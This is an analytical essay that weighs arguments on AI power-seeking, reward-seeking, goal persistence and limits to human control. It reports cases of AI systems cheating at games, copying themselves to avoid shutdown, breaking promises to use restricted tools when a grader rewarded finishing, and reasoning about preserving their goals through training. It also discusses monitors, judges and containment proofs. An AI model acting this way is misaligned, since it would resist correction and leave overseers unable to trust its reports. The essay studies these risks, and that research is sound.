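He also denies that keeping choices open amounts to seeking survival. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The example shows that an agent can be biased toward keeping choices open without being biased toward survival, but it is unusual because staying safe ends all further choice. Ordinarily, an agent has to stay in existence to choose anything later, so the two biases will often coincide.

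Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is partly true but mostly false. His results are closer to Tarsney's than that suggests. Both writers find that most random goals favour keeping options open, and neither proves that this leads an agent to take power from people. Gallow notes that people might threaten an agent's future choices but might also create new ones, since other decision-makers force an agent to make more decisions.

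Even an agent that pursued power might stop well short of causing a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power but don't always destroy their rivals, partly because they may place some value on the welfare of people in other countries. This comparison is reassuring only if the AI system also places some value on people.

### Can one count goals?

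Thorstad has three objections to using Turner's theorem as evidence for catastrophe. The first is that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, while the third claim is about taking power from humanity. An agent in a good position to achieve its goals has power in Turner's sense even if its goal is to save whales.

His second objection is about how one divides the world into states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown bay in the warehouse with "Dreamland", a set of nine harmless states in which the robot does things like counting sheep. The robot can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. There are now twelve places to end up, nine of them in Dreamland, so the best policy enters Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 75%, compared with 25% for the single shutdown state.

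Thorstad argues that the theorem is weak evidence of a lasting danger. If it predicts behaviour, engineers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the nine rewards aren't independent, and the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

This objection applies less to Tarsney's argument about survival, because it doesn't count states. Tarsney instead compares the options of a surviving agent with those of a destroyed one, and argues that the survivor can do everything the destroyed agent can by doing nothing. But the argument assumes that surviving has no drawbacks for the agent. If an agent has to defy its operators to survive, that changes what they do next, and the results may be worse for its goals than shutdown.

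Thorstad's third objection is that the number of dangerous reward functions doesn't show how likely a dangerous agent is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would mean that most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor an AI system's training shuffles values at random.

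Because of this objection, the 3/4 from the warehouse can't be used as a forecast, but the objection doesn't show that training produces safe goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney, answering an earlier version of the critique, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, says he has given no argument that the goals of real systems will be anything like random. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Estimating that chance requires knowing what training does to a system's goals, which can't be learned from a theorem about random goals.

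### Understanding a limit and respecting it

Thorstad has another reason to doubt the third claim, which is that language models understand much that people leave unsaid. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it gives everyone tumours, because this is the quickest way to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

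This answer is good evidence against one route to disaster. In Russell's story, people give a machine a goal that leaves out nearly everything they care about, and the machine has no other guidance. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and it can usually tell that someone who wants a cure for cancer doesn't want more cancer. Developers can also give it limits in plain language, without writing a formula for each one.

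But a system can understand a limit without respecting it. Most bank robbers know that robbery is wrong, and Thorstad doesn't rob banks because he cares about other people, not just because he knows the rule. His questions to GPT-4o tested only what it would say, and the case was an imaginary one in which it had nothing to gain by breaking the limit.

Language models' behaviour in games gives some reason to doubt that a system that recognises a limit will always respect it. GPT-4o often tampered with Palisade's chess game under the stronger prompt, but nobody had forbidden this, so it may not have recognised a limit. That explanation fits GPT-5's cheating at tic-tac-toe less well, because GPT-5 sometimes cheated even when the summary of its reasoning included doubts about whether this was fair. Recognising a possible objection therefore did not reliably stop it, although the stakes were trivial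 and a system that cheats at tic-tac-toe might still refuse to hurt anyone.

A direct question is also least informative about the systems that would be most dangerous. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have little reason to announce the plan. If it understood people well enough to know what they would object to, it would also know which answer to his question about tumours they would find acceptable.

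## Whether training gives capable systems goals beyond their task

Turner's theorem doesn't establish which goals training gives a real system. MIRI, the nonprofit that expects extinction by default, thinks any system that can complete long and difficult projects will pursue goals persistently, however developers train it, because it couldn't complete such projects any other way.

### Why long tasks call for persistence

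MIRI calls a system's behaviour goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings. When Nate Soares, MIRI's president, writes that an AI system "wants" something, he means that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had desires.

MIRI starts from the fact that plans go wrong. An agent organising a conference may find that the hall has closed, the main speaker is ill and the bank has rejected a payment. MIRI argues that to finish the job, the agent needs both the skill to get around each obstacle and a disposition to keep using that skill. People used to remark that ChatGPT didn't seem to pursue goals and that it was bad at long tasks such as writing a series of novels, and MIRI thinks these two observations are connected. It adds that OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead than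 earlier models, was also more tenacious.

Some simple arithmetic supports this part of the argument. Suppose a project has 200 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of running into an obstacle. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle will finish with probability

0.98^200 ≈ 1.8%

An agent that gets past 95% of obstacles fails at only 0.1% of steps, so it will finish with probability

0.999^200 ≈ 82%

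Developers who train agents to complete long projects will therefore tend to get persistent ones.

MIRI then argues, less convincingly, that a goal-oriented system will treat people who interfere as obstacles, just as it would treat a wall. But an agent could learn to treat a person's refusal differently from a broken web link. Suppose one obstacle in 20 is a person telling the agent to stop. If the agent always obeys and gets past 95% of the other obstacles, it still finishes about 68% of its projects. Human employees manage long projects in much this way, and most accept it when a manager cancels one.

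The same figures show why developers might end up with an agent that doesn't stop when told to. If they reward only finished projects, training favours the agent that overrides people, because it succeeds 82% of the time and the obedient one 68%. Developers could remove this pressure by rewarding an agent for stopping when told to, but their scoring would have to recognise those cases.

The length of a task also doesn't determine how far a goal extends. An agent organising a conference may need to work towards its success for six months, but the task doesn't require it to carry on afterwards or seek more conferences to organise. Strong pressure towards an outcome doesn't always produce ambitious behaviour either, since a system trained above all never to lose at chess might refuse to play.

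Even a persistent agent would be dangerous only if it had the wrong goals. MIRI expects it would have the wrong goals, and compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people didn't end up wanting only that. They acquired a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once led them to good nutrition and now leads many of them to junk food. MIRI predicts that training will leave AI systems with similarly unreliable substitutes for the intended goal, as it did with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

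### Inherited personas

Amodei thinks this argument tacitly assumes that an AI model pursues one narrow goal and picks whatever means serve it best. Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of human writing. In his account, this *pre-training* gives the model many humanlike motivations, or "personas", and later *post-training* mostly selects among them rather than creating a new goal.

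Post-training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve. For example, developers could reward a bookkeeping agent for asking permission before it moves money. The agent would then learn a procedure, instead of having to infer which means are acceptable from the goal of balanced accounts. This is one way an agent could learn to keep trying when it finds a broken link but stop when a person refuses.

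OpenAI has tried to train such traits directly. It built realistic conversations that test honesty, concern for human welfare and *corrigibility* (openness to correction) when the model is under pressure to act otherwise. It then used some of them in reinforcement learning and reported evidence that the approach can work.

Amodei's account doesn't make him confident that models are safe, because human writing contains bad characters as well as good ones. He rejects the view that whatever keeps a robot vacuum cleaner from going wrong also keeps a model from going wrong. AI companies have already seen their models deceive people, blackmail them in tests and develop obsessions. He expects some of this odd behaviour to be coherent and persistent, especially as models become able to do longer tasks, and some to be destructive. He thinks a very capable model whose behaviour combined these traits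 could threaten humanity.

His examples don't depend on a model calculating that power is useful. A model might have read so many stories about AI rebellions that it expects to rebel too. It might take an argument about the treatment of animals to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality, as some people do.

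The persona account explains some things that the single-goal account doesn't. A system with one fixed goal should not change its behaviour as much as GPT-6 Astra did when testers reworded one sentence about a chess game. But Amodei describes a model at the start of post-training, and developers have been using more and more reinforcement learning since. Researchers would need experiments to find out how much of the original persona survives.

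### Whether a machine can care about surviving

In July 2025 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that had learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He said it really didn't want anyone to shut it down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in April 2026, compares his story with transcripts from Apollo Research. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They also gave it an email saying that the company had abandoned this aim and was shutting the chatbot down, and describing how it might copy itself.

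These details make a survival instinct an unlikely explanation. They do less to weaken the argument Hinton gave the magazine, which, like Omohundro's, is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it must survive to achieve its goals. The researchers had told the chatbot to care about renewable energy, and copying itself was a means to that end. But the email had described the method, so it is harder to say how much the chatbot worked out for itself.

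Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that intelligence doesn't work as Hinton assumes. A person who goes to get someone a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources, or do everything possible to avoid being stopped. Her example is a good objection to the idea that agents will protect themselves without limit. It is a weaker objection to the modest claim that an agent will avoid an interruption when doing so is easy, since the same person does look before crossing the road.

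Mitchell also pointed out that nobody expects Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to worry about being shut off mid-clip. She thinks people imagine a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language so well. But unlike Sora, which only produces clips, many language-model agents can run commands. Mitchell herself warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

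Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, thinks that caring about survival requires a body that maintains itself. A living cell must keep taking in food and energy or it falls apart, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A language model's words don't affect whether the model stays intact. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it practises them but which overheats if it practises too much. Given a task, it might ask to wait until tomorrow. Such a robot would put survival ahead of its owner's goals, so survival could not be merely a subgoal of its task.

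Di Paolo's account gives a good reason to deny that today's models fear death. But it gives little reassurance about control, because an agent that disables its off switch to finish a report is as hard to stop as one that does so out of fear. The essay concludes that people need not worry about AI developing a will to live and resisting shutdown unless they tell it to. The exception matters because giving agents goals and telling them to persist is a normal way to use them.

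Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, objects to saying that computers want things. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argues that computers follow simple instructions but can produce results too complex for anyone to predict. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine a program's output from its code. Fortnow warns against mistaking this complexity for desire. Even if an AI system seems to pursue goals, he considers this "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

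One reader asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, following low-level instructions is compatible with having goals. In his own phrasing, Fortnow also concedes much of what MIRI's argument requires. If training can give a system goal-oriented behaviour, people have to deal with that behaviour whether or not they call it agency.

Fortnow, Amodei and Quanta all published their pieces before July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Quanta's statement that AI systems show no evidence of having developed goals of their own is now dated, since it describes what was known that spring. The break-in doesn't affect Fortnow's and Di Paolo's claims about what it takes to want something.

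### From one game to many tasks

Each AlphaZero network practised a single game, and the score matched what the designers wanted. Language-model agents train on many kinds of tasks, such as fixing software, solving maths problems and searching the web. Each attempt is scored by a *grader*, which may be an automatic test or another AI model. Graders make mistakes. For example, a test meant to check that a program works may pass one that only prints the expected answers.

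An equation that George Price devised for biological evolution helps to show which habits spread under training like this. In its simplest form,

change in T = Cov(w, s) / w̄

- T is the share of a model's answers that have some trait.
- s is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it.
- w is the factor by which training makes an answer more or less common, before rescaling so that all the shares add up to 100%.
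- w̄ is the average of w over all answers.
- Cov(w, s) is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to have a higher w.

Suppose a model puts a table in 20% of its answers. Those answers score 0.8 on average and the rest score 0.6, and training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores. The average score is 0.64 and the covariance between having a table and the score is 0.032, so in one round the share of answers with tables rises by 0.032 / 0.64, or 5 percentage points, to 25%. After ten rounds, the share reaches 82%.

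The answers with tables may have scored higher because they were also more careful, not because of the tables. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this possibility with a small artificial model whose reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. The researchers added a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward, and the equation closely tracked how common the trait became. A trait that no action displayed at the start could not spread.

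That last result connects the equation to Amodei's personas. Pre-training determines which tendencies a model has and how common each one is, and reinforcement learning then makes some more common and others less. A rare persona may become common if it scores well, or if it tends to occur alongside something else that does.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring these pressures, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

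A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, divided equally among the different kinds of task. The odds of the system using a specialised trick rise by 20% in each round on the kind of task the trick suits. The odds of it using a general habit rise by only 5% a round, but they rise on every kind of task.

| Kinds of task | Rounds for each kind | Growth in the odds of a specialised trick | Growth in the odds of the general habit |
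|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 83 million times | 132 times |
| 4 | 25 | 95 times | 132 times |
| 10 | 10 | 6 times | 132 times |
| 100 | 1 | 1.2 times | 132 times |

The specialised trick easily dominates when there is only one kind of task, but the general habit grows faster when there are four or more. If the habit starts out with a tenth of the trick's odds, it needs at least eight kinds of task to overtake the trick. An earlier online essay, *Physics of RL*, found a similar pattern in a toy model, where reward-seeking that started out rarer could still come to dominate if training was diverse enough.

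The calculation assumes that what a model learns in one task carries over to the others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* thought training would favour reward-seeking only if it transferred between tasks better than the model could learn separate skills for each one. Another participant noted that arithmetic is also useful in almost every task and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Training on varied tasks favours general habits of every kind, including checking one's work and doing what the user asked.

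Whether reward-seeking beats honest helpfulness therefore depends on the graders. If they always rewarded what people wanted, the two habits would score equally well. But suppose graders reward the wrong thing in 5% of tasks, so that a helpful model earns 0.95 on average and a reward-seeking model earns 1. If training again favours habits in proportion to their scores, then after 100 rounds the odds of reward-seeking relative to helpfulness will have grown by a factor of

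(1 / 0.95)^100 ≈ 169

Real training doesn't follow such a simple rule, and developers can add safety training to counter the effect. Still, the example shows that small, consistent grading errors can matter a great deal. It also qualifies the lesson from CoinRun, where variety in training helped because touching the coin was exactly what earned the points. When the score and the intended goal sometimes differ, variety can remove a narrow bad habit while strengthening a general one.

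### Teaching o3 what its grader wanted

It is hard to tell whether a model is pursuing a high score or the intended goal, since the two usually lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 21 July 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to distinguish them. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's beliefs about its grader's preferences cause its behaviour.

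To teach the model what the grader liked, the researchers wrote fictional news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treated the claim as fact, and trained the model further on them. They did this rather than state the claim in a prompt because models can be suspicious of claims made that way. In one version, the graders in the documents preferred one way of writing a repeated operation in the programming language Python, while the users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse.

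Training two copies with opposite beliefs rules out some innocent explanations. If a single copy had learned only that graders liked a certain style, it might have used that style because it assumed users liked it too, or because the documents mentioned it so often. Here, each copy had to choose between the grader and someone who wanted the opposite. For a feature *f* of the model's answers, the researchers calculated

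grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate of *f* when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and 100 percentage points for one that always followed the grader.

They applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On questions of coding style, later versions tended to side with the grader more. In comparisons without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to everyone.

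Another test was about honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the results:

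| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually kept its promise when it believed honesty would score well, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted it to finish the task. It was therefore neither consistently dishonest nor consistently obedient to the leadership. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

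The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, which raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The team also trained three copies of the model to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each copy favoured. The test therefore probably measures a real tendency, at least on tasks like these.

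The o3 results come from a single training run, and the public never used those versions. Other models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. But being aware of a grader is weaker than acting to please it. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its training environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

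*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course, and it doesn't overturn the result for o3. But it suggests that reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking in every model. Nobody yet knows whether model size, the amount of training or the mix of tasks explains the difference.

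### Reward, lasting goals and power

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list and scores it on the number of names left. If the agent deletes patients' names, it is seeking reward within the task. If it keeps working to shorten the list after the hospital has moved it to other duties, it has a lasting goal about the world. If it takes control of the hospital's computers to gain more influence over what happens next, it is seeking power.

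The o3 study is good evidence of the first tendency. According to the evaluator METR, the agents that broke into Hugging Face also seem to have acted mainly to learn how their test was scored. A reward-seeking agent is fairly easy to direct while people control an accurate grader, as the late version of o3 was when it believed honesty would be rewarded. It becomes dangerous when the grader is wrong or absent. Reward-seeking also makes good results on safety tests less informative, because an agent might behave well only when it expects to be scored.

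Reward-seeking within a task doesn't imply a lasting goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as one that wants a high score in the current episode (a single attempt at a task), and warns that similar motives carry different risks. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it so that developers won't change its goals. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives, so the o3 results can't distinguish between them.

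The best hint of concern for the future comes from GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that it occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later training. In some cases it considered that a bad action could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. In these examples, however, GLM-5.3 appeared to think it was protecting goals that its developers shared. These selected transcripts show that a model can take its future behaviour into account, but not that it has a stable goal across many tasks.

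None of these studies tests whether a model wants power. An agent that seeks only a high score in the current episode may have a reason to get hold of the grading code, but it has little reason to build influence that would help it after the episode ends. Turner's theorem applies most strongly to patient agents, so o3's increased sensitivity to its grader doesn't by itself make it more likely to seek lasting power. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that researchers could use its method to study other tendencies. For example, they could teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which of two equally well-scored actions would leave it with more influence later, and see whether the copies chose differently.

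## Whether human control must fail even if no AI system seeks power

Several arguments that loss of control is inevitable do not depend on AI systems having particular goals. They rely on limits to what anyone can prove about a computer program, on the difficulty of stating an objective exactly, or on people's reasons for handing decisions to machines.

### Control with complete certainty

Roman Yampolskiy, the safety researcher who thinks the chance of controllable AI is 1% or 2%, has argued for years that full control is impossible. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop, and describes four ways the car could respond:

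- Under *explicit* control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for orders. It stops at a gym because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

His case against explicit control is a paradox in which someone orders the machine, "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. Delegated control fails because the machine is in charge. He regards the other two kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

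The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order a person might give. The same is true of people who take orders, such as waiters. A machine given a paradoxical order could answer that the order makes no sense and ask for another, and people would still be able to direct, correct and stop the machine.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is narrower than the word "uncontrollable" suggests. He claims that people can't have both safety and control "with 100% certainty", a standard that no car's brakes meet either. He defends this standard by arguing that partial safety is worthless when all of humanity is at stake. That is a good reason to want the risk to be very small, but it doesn't show that the risk must be large. He also accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, so his argument is about much more general systems, especially ones that improve themselves.

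### Reducing harm to the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) presents a more rigorous argument using the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the reason with a story about a librarian whose catalogue states whether each book will have a sequel. One author announces in a book that they will look up its entry and do the opposite, so any entry the librarian writes for that book will be wrong. Similarly, for any program meant to predict what other programs do, someone can write a program that checks the prediction about itself and does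 the opposite.

Alfonseca and colleagues then show that predicting harm is at least as hard:

1. Suppose a program called Harm(R, D) always says correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which first runs T on I, in isolation from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
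4. Running Harm on HaltHarm would then reveal whether T halts on I, for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containment as blocking a program when it would harm people and allowing it otherwise. That requires deciding whether any given program would harm people. The paper argues that no program can decide this in every case, and concludes that no program can carry out containment.

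The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. A checker that may answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know" is still possible. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's result allows an algorithm to solve the halting problem for some programs. People could run only the programs that such a checker approves. They would have to reject some harmless programs, and whether this is acceptable depends on how many useful systems the checker can approve.

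Alfonseca and colleagues expect that it would approve too few. Engineers already use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, but only for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. The group thinks a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or poverty could never be so restricted. That may be right, but it is a prediction about which systems will be useful, and the theorem doesn't support it.

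The theorem also doesn't show that greater capability makes control harder. HaltHarm has only two steps and no intelligence. The proof requires only that a system can run any other program, which an ordinary web browser can do. The difficulty appears even in tiny programs. The group mentions a machine with six internal states, found in 2010, that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps and then stops. AlphaZero, by contrast, plays superhuman chess but always finishes choosing a move after a limited search, so the halting problem is no obstacle to checking it.

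The same article notes that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people still use their phones every day. If the theorem alone showed that people couldn't control a superintelligence, it would also show that they can't control their phones.

### Systems built to be checked

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that because nobody can verify an *arbitrary* AI system, developers should build systems from parts they have already proved safe, combined in ways that keep them safe. They also argue that developers should make sure the system always stops after a limited number of steps.

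One of their designs adds a second program, the judge, which checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. If both programs always finish, every final output is certain to pass the judge's test.

The group acknowledges that this moves the difficulty to the judge, because someone has to write a program that recognises a bad output. That is easy for chess moves but much harder for an email asking a bank to transfer money, since the same email may be honest or fraudulent depending on facts it doesn't mention. Testing every possible input in advance is also infeasible, because a system that reads 3,000 characters, each stored as eight bits, has 2^24,000 possible inputs, a number more than 7,000 digits long.

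*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that an agent running a language model in a loop may never stop, even if the model always finishes its answers. The judge has also approved each answer only on its own, and a series of acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable result. A counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps solves the first problem but limits how long the agent can work.

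In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that this approach fails once systems can rewrite themselves. He grants that people can in principle verify a fixed, finite system at one moment, though the computation may be too large in practice. But he proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He adds that having a second AI system supervise the first can't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would also have to be general and would need its own supervisor.

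He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and he calls such systems narrow, which isn't how most people use the word. A language model with frozen parameters can still translate, write software and plan a holiday. The theorem also doesn't prevent developers from verifying each change before they allow it. In practice, the theorem is a warning about systems that redesign themselves faster than anyone can check the new versions.

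The strongest wording comes from Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), who say in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that they have proved misalignment is inevitable. They mean that *perfect* alignment is unattainable, and they still hope for "soft controllability" from a mixture of agents with different outlooks that keep one another in check. To test the idea, they had language models debate ten ethical questions while contrarian agents tried to change their answers. Open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. The experiment measured how easily models can be persuaded, but it did not show that a group of agents would restrain one that tried to dominate the rest.

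All these proofs are about what an algorithm can guarantee. A system may be safe even if nobody can prove it, just as a program may run forever even if nobody can prove that it will.

### Pushing an imperfect objective too hard

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that this will eventually cause attempts to control general-purpose AI to fail unless people limit how far they optimise it.

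Developers want some outcome, G, but they can train a system only on a score, M, that stands in for it. The trained system also falls slightly short of the best possible score, because models are finite, data are limited and training ends before it finds the best solution. Maier and colleagues write the gap between score and goal as

ξ = M − G

Systems with very high scores have a high G, a high ξ or both. Mathematical results for particular families of probability distributions suggest that the effect of choosing such systems depends on which of the two takes extreme values more often. If G does, more optimisation keeps helping, but if ξ does, it eventually stops helping and may do harm.

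In an invented example, a developer creates many candidate systems and keeps the one with the highest score. Most candidates have real values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and their scores are accurate. One in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it a score of 100 and a real value of −50.

| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average real value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
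| 10 | 1% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −27.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −50.0 |

Selecting from a few candidates helps, but selecting from many is disastrous. If the flaw gave a candidate a score of only 5, however, the best sound candidate out of 1,000 would almost always score above 9 and win, and selecting from even more would do no harm. Strong selection therefore makes an imperfect objective fail only if the objective scores some flawed solutions above good ones.

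Game programs provide examples of both cases. AlphaZero kept getting better at chess as it trained, though it never reached perfect play. An AI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners got worse at racing because it scored more points by going in circles than by finishing the course.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't tell beforehand which case they are in, because they can't write down G exactly. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because a score leaves out many aspects of human preferences. The worry is reasonable, but the mathematics doesn't establish it.

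A bad result also differs from a loss of control. A developer who notices that the winning system has a value of −50 can throw it away. To explain why people couldn't do this, the paper brings in instrumental convergence and argues that optimisation favours systems that resist correction. The last step of the argument therefore depends on power-seeking. Without it, the remaining danger is that people will notice the harm too late. The paper also proposes stopping optimisation early or restricting the model's capacity, which would make no sense if the outcome were inevitable.

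### As many responses as disturbances

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), proposed the law of *requisite variety* in 1956. It holds that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heating system, which must be powerful enough to warm a room during a blizzard. It must also react often enough, because a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless however powerful the heater was.

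In its simplest form, the law is a matter of counting. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The controller then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below

D / R

With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, there will be at least 4 outcomes. Keeping to a single outcome would take 12 responses.

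Yampolskiy sees this as evidence that people can't control a superintelligence, which could face and create an almost unlimited number of situations. He also cites Ashby and Roger Conant's related theorem that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. He argues that people can't model something far more intelligent than themselves.

The counting argument fails if one response works for many disturbances. A game of chess can reach an enormous number of positions, but unplugging the computer ends the game from any of them. Passengers can use a train's emergency brake without knowing how the engine works. People need separate responses only for situations that call for different treatment, and they need to model only the features that distinguish those situations.

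This is more reassuring about stopping a system than about directing it. An off switch can't turn a bad plan for treating cancer into a good one, and it works only if somebody presses it in time. People can use tools, including other AI systems, to add to the responses available to them, but then they have to rely on those tools.

Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's observation that a controller reacting to errors can never be completely successful, because it detects a disturbance only after something has gone wrong. An ordinary thermostat works this way and still keeps a room comfortable.

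### Why people hand over decisions

A system that always obeyed could still leave people with little control if they couldn't think of sensible orders. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. In one story, the humans do only jobs that ants can understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, and they don't know what to do when a disease destroys the colonies. In another, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. The ants direct the humans less as the humans become freer to help.

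The comparison with ants assumes an enormous gap in understanding. Conitzer himself suggests that people who expect alignment to succeed may have a less extreme system in mind. Unlike ants, humans can also ask for an explanation.

Passive loss of control doesn't require such a gap. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from the premise that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions. It predicts that people will then give them most of the decisions where competence matters, and will eventually stop determining the future themselves. A companion page, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, compares the problem to a car's stopping distance, since even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react.

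This is the only argument in the group in which capability clearly matters. The better a system performs, the more sense it makes to rely on it, and the harder it is to justify paying people who almost never need to step in.

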